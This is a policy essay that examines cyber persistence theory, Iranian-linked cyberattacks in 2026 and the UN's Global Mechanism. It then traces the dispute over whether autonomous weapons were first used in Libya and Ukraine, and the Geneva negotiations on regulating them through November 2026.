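Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, three American specialists in cyber strategy, think that declaring thresholds is the wrong approach. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), they argue that deterrence suits conflicts in which an enemy stays out until it decides to attack, whereas states connected to the same networks constantly exploit one another's weaknesses. If a government waits for an intruder to cross a threshold before responding, the small losses it suffers below that threshold can add up over the years to a strategic defeat.

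Their alternative is persistent engagement, which means that a state should constantly look for intruders, publish their tools and disrupt their operations, on foreign networks if necessary. US Cyber Command adopted the idea in 2018. The three expect this contact to produce stability as each side learns what the other will tolerate. They call the result agreed competition, in which rivals struggle continually but stay below the level of an armed attack. Like Schelling, they believe that enemies can arrive at limits without negotiating, but they expect the limits to develop through repeated practice.

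Critics ask for evidence that the practice teaches anyone restraint. On the day of the 2018 American elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. The Washington Post found no evidence that this had dissuaded Russia from later cyberattacks. Supporters can answer that the operation was meant to keep the company quiet on election day and did so. But success by that measure provides little evidence on whether constant contact produces stability.

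A second criticism is that persistent engagement could lead to escalation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that past cyber operations have been neither escalatory nor especially effective, and that a policy of pre-emptive attacks could make them escalatory without making them more effective. A team that enters a Russian or Chinese network to watch for attacks has to behave much like a team preparing one, so persistent engagement produces more intrusions that a frightened government could mistake for preparations for an attack.

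The theory also relies on a threshold more than its language suggests. Agreed competition stays stable only while both sides recognise roughly where armed attack begins, and decades of law and declared policy did much to set that limit. Volt Typhoon makes the problem harder because China may see access to a water utility as ordinary competition, since nothing has broken, while the United States sees preparation for war. However, American defenders found those intrusions by hunting for them, and a red line would not have revealed them.

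### The attacks of 2026 and the UN's permanent forum

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iranian-linked hackers soon joined the fighting. On 11 March a group called Handala attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. According to The Cipher Brief, the group wiped nearly 80,000 devices and stole 50 terabytes of data, and ambulance crews across Maryland lost a system for sending heart readings to hospitals. The same account links Handala to the Revolutionary Guard in one passage and to Iran's intelligence ministry in another, so it is hard to tell which part of the Iranian government sponsors the group. Israel bombed a compound in Tehran that housed much of Iran's hacking operation, but the cyberattacks continued.

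Other hackers attacked programmable controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Officials in Minnesota reported attacks on more than 30 water systems in late July. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site, cites an American think tank's count of at least twelve affected states and notes that nobody had yet formally attributed all of the attacks to Iran. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that hackers stopped a small British power plant for four days at around the same time. Officials said the wider grid was never in danger. CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* (2026) also describes the hackers as linked to Iran, which is a weaker claim than saying that its government ordered the attack.

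In November the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that Iranian state groups and criminals sympathetic to Iran were increasingly attacking transport, health care, water, energy and finance. Vestnik Kavkaza (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, adds that he did not say whether these attackers had caused large failures at Microsoft and the US aviation authority the week before.

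The list Biden had given Putin included energy, water and health care, but he had addressed it to Russia. A general promise not to use cyber tools first would also have been open to dispute, because Iran was responding to bombing and its government could argue that an air strike releases the victim from such a promise. This dispute did not arise over the gas rule, because Britain and Germany understood that it applied even while they were bombing each other.

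Governments now discuss these matters in a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, after two decades of temporary groups. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, they agreed by consensus to create it in July 2025, in a report that again described the norms as voluntary and non-binding. The first full session ran from 20 to 24 July 2026 in New York. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists ransomware, attacks on critical infrastructure and state-backed proxies among the main worries. Several delegations added that AI speeds up the search for flaws and lets less skilled attackers take part.

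States immediately resumed their old dispute over whether the rules should be binding. Russia and some other states want legally binding rules, while most Western governments prefer to keep them voluntary, according to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026). A treaty would make little difference to an attacker who expects to stay anonymous, and voluntary norms did not stop the attacks on Ukraine. The states also argued about who could attend. Governments shut out 50 of 92 outside organisations, 43 of them over Russian objections, according to Hakmeh and Kaspar's *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (2026). Kommersant notes that European states blocked some Russian groups too. The excluded organisations included security companies, whose staff often investigate attacks before any government does.

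One delegation asked for health care, energy and water to be "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict", according to a United Nations transcript of the session. That rule would be simpler than the 2015 norm and, unlike the norm, would apply in wartime. The International Committee of the Red Cross pressed for a shared understanding of how the laws of war protect civilians and their data from cyber operations, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*. A working group on threats to critical infrastructure, led by Australia and Egypt, was due to take up the subject in December 2026, in a week of meetings listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* lists threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and helping states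 improve their defences as the mechanism's five areas of work, which do not include verification.

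## Libya, Ukraine and the dispute over whether autonomous weapons have been used

A rule against being the first to use autonomous weapons assumes that everyone would recognise the first use. That first use may already have happened in Libya in spring 2020, but in November 2026 governments, campaigners and experts still disagreed about whether it had. The war in Ukraine has made the question harder, because armies there have gradually handed more of each attack to software, with no obvious moment at which a person stopped choosing the target.

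### Two sentences in a report on Libya

In early 2020 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander who controlled eastern Libya, were besieging the UN-backed government in Tripoli. Turkey sent drones, artillery and air defences to the government, whose troops went on the offensive in late March. The United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that either "unmanned combat aerial vehicles", which a pilot flies from the ground, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

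The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small drone with rotors and an explosive charge. It is a loitering munition, meaning it circles until it has a target and then dives into the target.

Neither sentence describes a particular attack. The word "or" leaves open which kind of aircraft hit the convoys, and "remotely engaged" suggests that a person was controlling at least some of them. "Programmed to attack" describes what the drones could do. The Panel gave no date or place for a strike by a Kargu-2, did not specify its mode, and reported nobody killed or wounded by one. The "significant casualties" mentioned in the next paragraph refer to Haftar's air defence systems. The Panel listed sources for this part of the report, including confidential military contacts, the UN mission in Libya, published analyses and social media, but did not connect any of them to the claim about autonomy.

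The Panel was more definite about the embargo. It identified a Kargu-2 in Libya on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible for delivering it. That finding did not depend on how the drone's targets were selected.

The passage became famous after two writers on drones, Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling, drew attention to it in May 2021, and some accounts dropped qualifications the Panel had made. A commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, stated that government forces had used Kargu-2 drones to strike a retreating column, leaving out the Panel's "or". Live Science's headline, *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, added deaths that the Panel had not reported. Other accounts were more careful. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer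 robots* (2021) called the incident the debut of such weapons "if confirmed", and a New York Times article, archived by News Sniffer as *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, noted that the Panel had not said whether there were casualties.

STM denied the story, and its chief executive said that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button" and used autonomy mainly to navigate. İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's arms procurement agency, also rejected the claim, saying in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish forces' procedure for giving the final order left no room for ambiguity. Both men had an interest in denying it, and neither published any record of the flights. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that it is difficult to verify whether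 the drone was in a fully autonomous mode, although the incident is widely portrayed as the first battlefield use of an autonomous weapon.

STM's advertising is also inconclusive. In a 2025 press release, the company called a version of the Kargu that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", but then described a test in which the drone made its dive "under operator control".

### Older weapons that choose targets

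Armies and navies have used autonomous weapons for decades, if the term means weapons that attack without a person choosing the particular target. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, protects ships from missiles that may arrive seconds after the radar detects them. In its automatic mode, it finds an incoming object, evaluates its speed and course, and fires. The crew can switch the mode off but does not approve each shot. The Israeli Harpy drone flies over an area and dives on any enemy radar it finds transmitting. Its operator chooses the area without knowing which radar it will hit, if any.

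The Panel's list of embargo breaches includes a Harpy, a weapon designed to choose its own target. The Panel identified it in Libya on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2. The entry records a delivery, not an attack. The Harpy had apparently reached the war first, but the argument that followed was about the Kargu-2. Kallenborn told Live Science that landmines are "essentially simple autonomous weapons", since they explode when someone steps on them, which would put the first use of autonomous weapons long before software existed.

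People who saw Libya as a turning point must therefore have been thinking of a narrower category of autonomous weapons. A Phalanx defends one ship, usually against missiles, and a Harpy attacks sources of radar signals, which civilians on a road do not emit. A drone that recognises trucks or soldiers through a camera could attack almost anywhere there are people. The difference is serious, but a rule based on it would need several qualifications, unlike "no gas". Nobody had publicly proposed that limit before 2020, so any autonomous attack by a Kargu-2 in Libya would not have broken an established rule.

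A witness could not have told whether a drone had chosen its own target, because a drone looks the same with or without a pilot steering it. Only a record of the commands it received could show who or what had chosen the target.

### Where a person stops deciding

Autonomy covers several functions, and an army can add them one at a time.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
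|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Flies the drone to a chosen place | Whether to attack, and what |
| Tracking | Keeps the camera on an object that the operator has marked | Whether to attack that object |
| Final approach | Steers into the marked object if the radio link fails | Nothing more, but the operator has already chosen the object |
| Target recognition | Points out objects that look like tanks or soldiers | Whether to attack each one, if there is time to look |
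| Target selection | Picks one of these objects and attacks it | The area, the time and the kinds of target, all in advance |

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) applies the term "critical functions" only to targeting, from identification to engagement, and not to navigation. STM's defence depends on the same distinction.

When software only steers a weapon's final approach, the decision to attack still seems to rest with a person. A soldier with a Javelin, an anti-tank missile the US Army has used since 1996, locks it onto a tank, fires and can then take cover while the missile guides itself. Few people call that an autonomous weapon. A drone that does the same for its last few hundred metres looks no different unless it loses sight of the target. Suppose the tank drives behind some trees and a tank comes out on the other side. If the software resumes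 the attack, it has followed the operator's choice if this is the same tank, but has chosen a new target if it is a different one.

When a system identifies targets, a person may formally approve every attack but have little basis for refusing. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, says in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) that operators of air defence systems sometimes have as little as ten seconds, hardly enough to check independently that the system has identified a target correctly. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and its operators had about a minute to object.

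Target selection is the most natural place to draw a line, because it is where a person plainly stops choosing the particular object to attack. But the commander has still made a decision. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a valley that he knows is empty of civilians may have exercised more judgement than an operator who approved a box on a screen in ten seconds. The line is also technically easy to cross, because a drone that can recognise a tank and steer into it already has most of what it needs to attack on its own. The remaining safeguard may be a request for approval that a programmer can remove.

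### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves cheap drones that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Each side jams the other's radio signals, and the video often fails near the target, where jammers are close and the drone is too low for a clear signal. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 percent of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets, for several reasons including jamming.

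Software that takes over for the final approach avoids this problem. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that the software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If that is right, an army needs five to ten drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. Few commanders would refuse such an improvement because of where it might lead, especially when a person still chooses the target.

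Each added function also exposes the next weakness. Once drones can finish an attack without a radio link, the defender gains by jamming them from further away. The pilot must then mark the target sooner, when it is only a speck on the screen, so software that recognises vehicles becomes more useful. If the link fails before the pilot has seen any target, only a drone that can select its own will hit anything. A drone maker can describe every stage as a small improvement on the last. The stages follow the pattern of salami tactics without anyone planning it, much like the bombing of cities in 1940.

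Autonomous functions short of choosing a target are well documented. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was paying the drone software company Auterion to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, which keep a drone on a moving target despite jamming. That September the Wall Street Journal described an attack in which software from the company Swarmer coordinated three Ukrainian drones and set the exact timing of their strike on a Russian position that soldiers had chosen.

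Almost all the evidence that weapons have selected their own targets comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drones had attacked Russian forces on a small scale without human oversight. Saker was selling the drone, and nobody independent confirmed the claim. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. The service had examined the drone's computer, which was powerful enough to run recognition software. This evidence comes from Russia's enemy and, as with the Kargu-2, concerns what the drone could do rather than what it did.

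Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 falls somewhere in between. The Ukrainian security service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. Planners had studied the airfields and chosen which aircraft to hit, so the software was completing an attack that people had set up in detail. A drone searching a road for any target would be different, even if it used the same program.

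In November 2026 the American broadcaster NPR still described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as subject to human control, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Ukrainian civilians told NPR that they felt "hunted" by drones on their way to the shops or to school. Remotely piloted drones can cause the same fear as autonomous ones, so the fear is not evidence of whether a person or a program chose the target.

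If armies in Ukraine have mostly not let weapons select their own targets, moral restraint is only one possible reason. Another possible reason is the risk of attacking their own tanks. Both sides use Soviet-designed models such as the T-72, which recognition software could easily confuse, and a drone that attacks its own side's tank is worse than one that misses. Since 2024 both armies have also countered jamming by flying large numbers of drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video, so radio jammers cannot interrupt it and the pilot stays in control until impact. It limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but its use shows that jamming need not always lead to more autonomy.

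### What people meant by "already used"

On 25 August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously. They evidently believed that nobody had crossed it yet, or at least that nobody could prove someone had. But two months earlier the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* had described autonomous weapons as "already a reality".

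News coverage of the August appeal looked equally inconsistent. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026), an AFP report, quoted the ICRC's Laurent Gisel as saying that such weapons "are already used in the battlefield", and added that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people. An Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), said neither organisation had confirmed that the weapons had been used on the battlefield. Farge reported for Reuters that some armed forces already had fully autonomous weapons, such as anti-missile systems on warships, but were not known to have used them against human targets.

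Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The ICRC does not limit the term "autonomous weapon" to weapons that attack people, so a ship's gun qualifies, and Gisel's statement would be true whatever happened in Libya. Governments in Geneva were still negotiating a legal definition. The red line in the August appeal was much narrower and covered only machines that target people.

When the Geneva talks ended in November, experts and activists still disagreed about whether autonomous weapons were in use. Experts cited by the German agency DPA saw no evidence that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons, IBTimes UK reported. Activists said that armed drones able to strike independently had already been deployed in "some select instances", though not widely, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group,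 said that killer robots were already here, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which cited the Guardian.

These statements can all be true if an army has fielded a drone with an autonomous mode but has never used that mode to attack anyone, which would be first deployment without first use. They could also all be sincere if such an attack has happened but left no evidence. The Associated Press report did not identify any of the instances, so outsiders cannot test the activists' claim.

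This uncertainty weakens a promise not to use autonomous weapons first, because such a promise normally lapses once an enemy has used them. Officers chose to treat the gas incidents at Jaslo and Bari as accidents. But a government that wanted to release autonomous drones today could cite Saker's interview, or the Ukrainian account of the V2U, to argue that its enemy had used them first, and the enemy could not easily disprove it.

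### Whether armies have already set the rule

Bode and Huelss think too much attention goes to law and diplomacy. They argue that armed forces create norms, or shared standards of what is appropriate, by designing, testing and using weapons, often before diplomats have discussed them. Of the four weapons they compare, governments regulated submarines, gas and nuclear weapons only after armed forces had used them in war, but banned blinding lasers before the lasers were fully operational. They also argue that once some states had armed drones, those states came to see killing selected individuals abroad as acceptable, although no treaty had changed to permit it.

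Bode and colleagues draw their main evidence on autonomy from air defence, where operators pick from a list of targets that the system proposes or have a short time to veto an attack. Repeated use has made this small role seem normal, and they call the reduced human control "an emerging, if not publicly expressed, norm". Engineers also contribute to this norm through the target profile, the set of features, such as weight or radar signature, by which a weapon recognises what to attack. With a wider profile, the weapon misses fewer real targets, but more things that nobody intended to attack also fit. Someone has to choose between these errors, and may do so years before any commander uses the weapon.

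One objection is that a practice cannot establish acceptance unless other governments know about it, because they cannot approve of an act, copy it or let it pass without knowing it happened. No government has admitted to an autonomous attack in Libya. STM and Demir both insisted that a person gives the order, and these denials may even be evidence of a norm against such attacks. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, holding that a state tends to confirm a rule when it defends apparently forbidden conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule.

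Bode and Huelss anticipate part of this objection. They concede that the practices they study fall far short of customary international law, which requires a general practice that states accept as law. Their claim is about what soldiers and designers come to regard as normal, which can change without any public statement. The objection is therefore strong against using Libya as a precedent, since the disputed event may never have happened. It is much weaker against the argument from air defence, where the systems have been in service for decades and nobody denies how they work.

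At a Turkish military exercise attended by personnel from 50 countries on 20 May 2026, twenty Kargu drones under one operator took off, flew to the area autonomously and attacked designated targets at the same time, according to STM (2026). The company said that 15 countries now used the drone. If people designated all the targets, as this account implies, the attack did not cross the line of letting machines select targets. But one operator cannot watch twenty video feeds closely enough to stop a drone heading for the wrong vehicle.

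## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to November 2026

No treaty on autonomous weapons existed when a Kargu-2 may have chosen its own target in Libya. Governments have discussed such a treaty in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty, which now has 128 member states, is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines or incendiary bombs. They decide by consensus, so a single member can block a new protocol. Supporters of a limit on autonomous weapons often cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which members agreed to before any army had used such lasers in war.

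### Why blinding lasers were easy to give up

The laser protocol, adopted in Vienna in October 1995, bans states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people using the naked eye or ordinary glasses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by giving the weapon another function. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200.

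Armies already relied on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these can blind a soldier who happens to look into the beam. The protocol exempts such accidents, as well as the use of lasers against enemy sensors. Armies therefore gave up only lasers meant to blind soldiers, and they already had guns to use against those soldiers. Blinding lasers also looked likely to become cheap, so rich countries had reason to fear them in other hands. A Chinese company had been advertising a portable laser for injuring eyes. Still, the United States gave up a rifle-mounted laser that its army was about to produce. The laser was meant to disable enemy optics but could also have blinded people, and the Pentagon cancelled it that same month.

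Lasers have not blinded large numbers of soldiers in any war since then. This is only weak evidence that the rule is strong, because few officers badly wanted the weapon. The hit rates reported from Ukraine suggest that officers have more reason to want autonomous weapons.

### From first meetings to an agreed text

The members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which first met in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, opposition from Russia, the United States and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). In 2023 the members gave the group the more cautious task of formulating "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

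The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it over three years and 30 days of formal meetings. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025, and its title refers to these repeated revisions. The initials stand for "Group of Governmental Experts" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

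### What "identify, select and engage" covers

The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon meets this definition only if it can recognise something as a possible target (identify), choose it for attack (select), and attack it (engage).

Suppose an officer wants to destroy the air defence radars in a valley. She marks the valley on a map, loads a list of radar signals into a loitering drone and launches it. The drone circles until it detects a signal on the list, then dives at the radar. The officer chose the kind of target but not the particular radar, and may not have known that one was there. The draft definition covers this drone because a weapon still counts when an operator sets the parameters of the target. It would also count if the radar's crew were away and nobody died.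 According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, delegates had argued over the word "lethal" and settled on keeping it while including weapons that destroy only objects.

Now suppose she gives the drone a camera and replaces the radar signals with a profile of a person carrying a rifle. The definition also covers this second mission. It determines which weapons the rules apply to, but does not by itself forbid either mission.

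Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair explained the final definition for the record. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depended on what a weapon "is capable of" doing, and the group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The laser protocol instead defined weapons by their purpose. Under a capability test, a government cannot exempt a weapon by claiming that it was built for something else. The test also covers a drone with an autonomous mode even when an operator approves every attack. But it includes weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which navies have used for decades, and governments will not attach strict rules to a category that includes those.

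The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" meant a group that the people planning the attack had picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that was given a category of targets and made its own choice within it still counted as autonomous. On this reading, the officer's drone would apparently fall outside the definition if she sent it against one battery she had already located, but inside it if she sent it after any radar in the valley. The drone and its flight could be identical in both cases, so only her orders would show which case applied.

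### How much judgement is enough

Most of the prohibitions in the December draft repeat existing law. States may not use inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons, attack civilians with any autonomous weapon, or use one whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to ensure it. Armies should limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly on its own, and someone should be able to switch it off in time, unless it shuts down or destroys itself.

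"Context-appropriate" means the amount of control can vary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether a person could exercise judgement indirectly, before the weapon selected its target. Indirect judgement seems reasonable for the radar mission, because military radars have distinctive signals and the officer can limit the drone to half an hour and a single attack.

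She can set the same limits when the target is a person with a rifle, but they help much less. The person may be a farmer, or a soldier about to surrender, and she cannot know which when she launches the drone. One military lawyer might conclude that nobody could exercise enough judgement in advance. Another might answer that the valley had been empty of civilians for months and that half an hour was short enough. Both would be applying the same phrase in good faith, and a bright-line rule is supposed to prevent that kind of disagreement.

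The phrase became weaker in 2026. At the March session the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Days earlier, the US government had penalised the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow its model in fully autonomous weapons. On 1 September Human Rights Watch, in its statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons (2026), urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and the American delegate later described the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment". In that order "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a government could argue that software may exercise the control.

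The group reached consensus partly by deleting text, including a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that states could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. The deletion left less in the text about possession and brought it closer to a set of rules on use.

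More of the text was cut in the last two days. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil regretted the loss of language on reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway regretted losing the requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted losing the legal review of weapons after modification. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

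### The Red Cross's line at people

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a simpler limit. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. A second proposal would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

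The ICRC wants the ban mainly because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to acquire any such weapon that armies develop. The restriction to objectives "by nature" is there because the use of an object can change. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the drone arrives.

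| Mission | Does the September definition cover the drone? | General rules on judgement and control | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack any military radar in the valley | Yes | Probably lawful, with limits on area and time | Allowed |
| Attack one radar battery the officer has located | Apparently not | Existing law applies | Allowed |
| Attack anyone in the valley carrying a rifle | Yes | Open to dispute | Forbidden |

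The ICRC's ban is much easier to apply, since an engineer could read a drone's target profile and say whether it described people. But the ban would still allow a drone programmed to find trucks to kill the people inside them, and some cases would be unclear. In Ukraine, soldiers often ride motorcycles to the front. An army that wanted to attack them could load a profile of a motorcycle and claim it was targeting vehicles, and someone would have to decide whether that profile "represents" a person.

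The ban would also forbid the mission in the third row even if there were no civilians in the valley. Governments that think such missions can be lawful see no reason to give them up, and the September report does not include the ban. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that governments should settle the question in treaty negotiations, not use it as a reason to delay them. The looser wording could win consensus because each government can interpret it as allowing its own practice.

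### What the governments want

A large majority of states want a treaty. In early September Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the convention's African members, supported negotiations. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Norway accepted that the agreed text had clear shortcomings but thought negotiators could fix them. Several of these states are flexible about the form of an agreement, and Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding parts.

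The United States argues that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and that governments should work out the details of how they apply. In a 2018 working paper, it argued that autonomy could save civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate or making them self-destruct if they miss. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard meant to vary with the weapon and the situation. At the preparatory meeting, the American delegate said the group needed more time for open questions, such as when to review a modified weapon, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice. In October, Washington suggested a five-year process to produce a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

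The American case is strongest against prohibitions that only repeat existing law, which already bans indiscriminate attacks by any means. It is weaker on the question the officer faces of how much of an attack a person may decide in advance. Existing law sets no limit in minutes or square kilometres, so in practice each army will choose its own. The United States also has an interest in that freedom. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that, in a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon foresees AI agents in "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

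Russia's delegate went further, telling the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages, including for compliance with the laws of war. He called human control an important element of compliance but said each state should decide what form it takes. An adversary could not then know what limit Russia had set.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, which resembles the Geneva Protocol's approach to gas. It later defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that hardly any army would want one. Among other conditions, the weapon had to be impossible to stop once launched. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, favouring a binding instrument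 "when conditions have matured". Hiebert cites research at Georgetown University on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, which found prototypes of AI for identifying and striking targets.

Israel praised the Geneva forum but stressed that the September report left open the nature of any instrument. Turkey, where the Kargu's manufacturer is based, joined the consensus but stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis of a binding treaty. It also said that references to control did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

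Ukraine has more immediate reasons for caution, since it is fighting a larger army and depends on drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2024. It could lose territory if it kept a rule that Russia ignored, and nobody in Geneva has offered it a way to detect Russian violations.

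### The votes and the November conference

In that 2024 vote, 166 states supported the resolution, three opposed it and 15 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The Assembly's next resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 to six with seven abstentions. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and the nine abstentions included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

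The vote totals barely changed, but the United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. That resolution set up further discussions in New York, while the more demanding 2026 resolution called for negotiations. The continued support of so many states suggests that they were not just being polite, though few of them build advanced weapons and most gave up nothing by voting yes.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in a video message he urged delegates to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. The proposal failed, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to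 more talks*.

Much of the week's argument was over which verb should describe the experts' work. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept "negotiate", so the members chose a word that Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates as "develop" and CNA as "elaborate". In the early hours of 21 November, they agreed that the experts would spend two years elaborating an instrument. Anews reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

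Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The members have made progress since 2021, when they left Geneva without an agreed definition or any concrete goal. But the states that objected to the word "negotiate" will still have a veto when the experts finish in 2028, and two more years of fighting may have made autonomous weapons harder to give up.

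### States checking themselves

The December draft provides for no inspections, no duty to report to other governments and no body to hear states' complaints. Each state reviews the legality of its own weapons, tests them and investigates its own incidents. The draft encourages governments to exchange their methods of legal review voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. A French delegate, speaking through an interpreter, listed "verification measures" among the contents of the September report, but he probably meant these national reviews and tests, since no other delegation mentioned outside checks.

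The loss of the traceability requirement may matter more than the absence of inspectors. A traceable weapon keeps enough of a record for someone to establish afterwards why it attacked a particular target. Such a record might have settled the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya. Under the requirement, the record would still have belonged to the army that used the weapon, but an army without a record cannot clear itself when an enemy accuses it.

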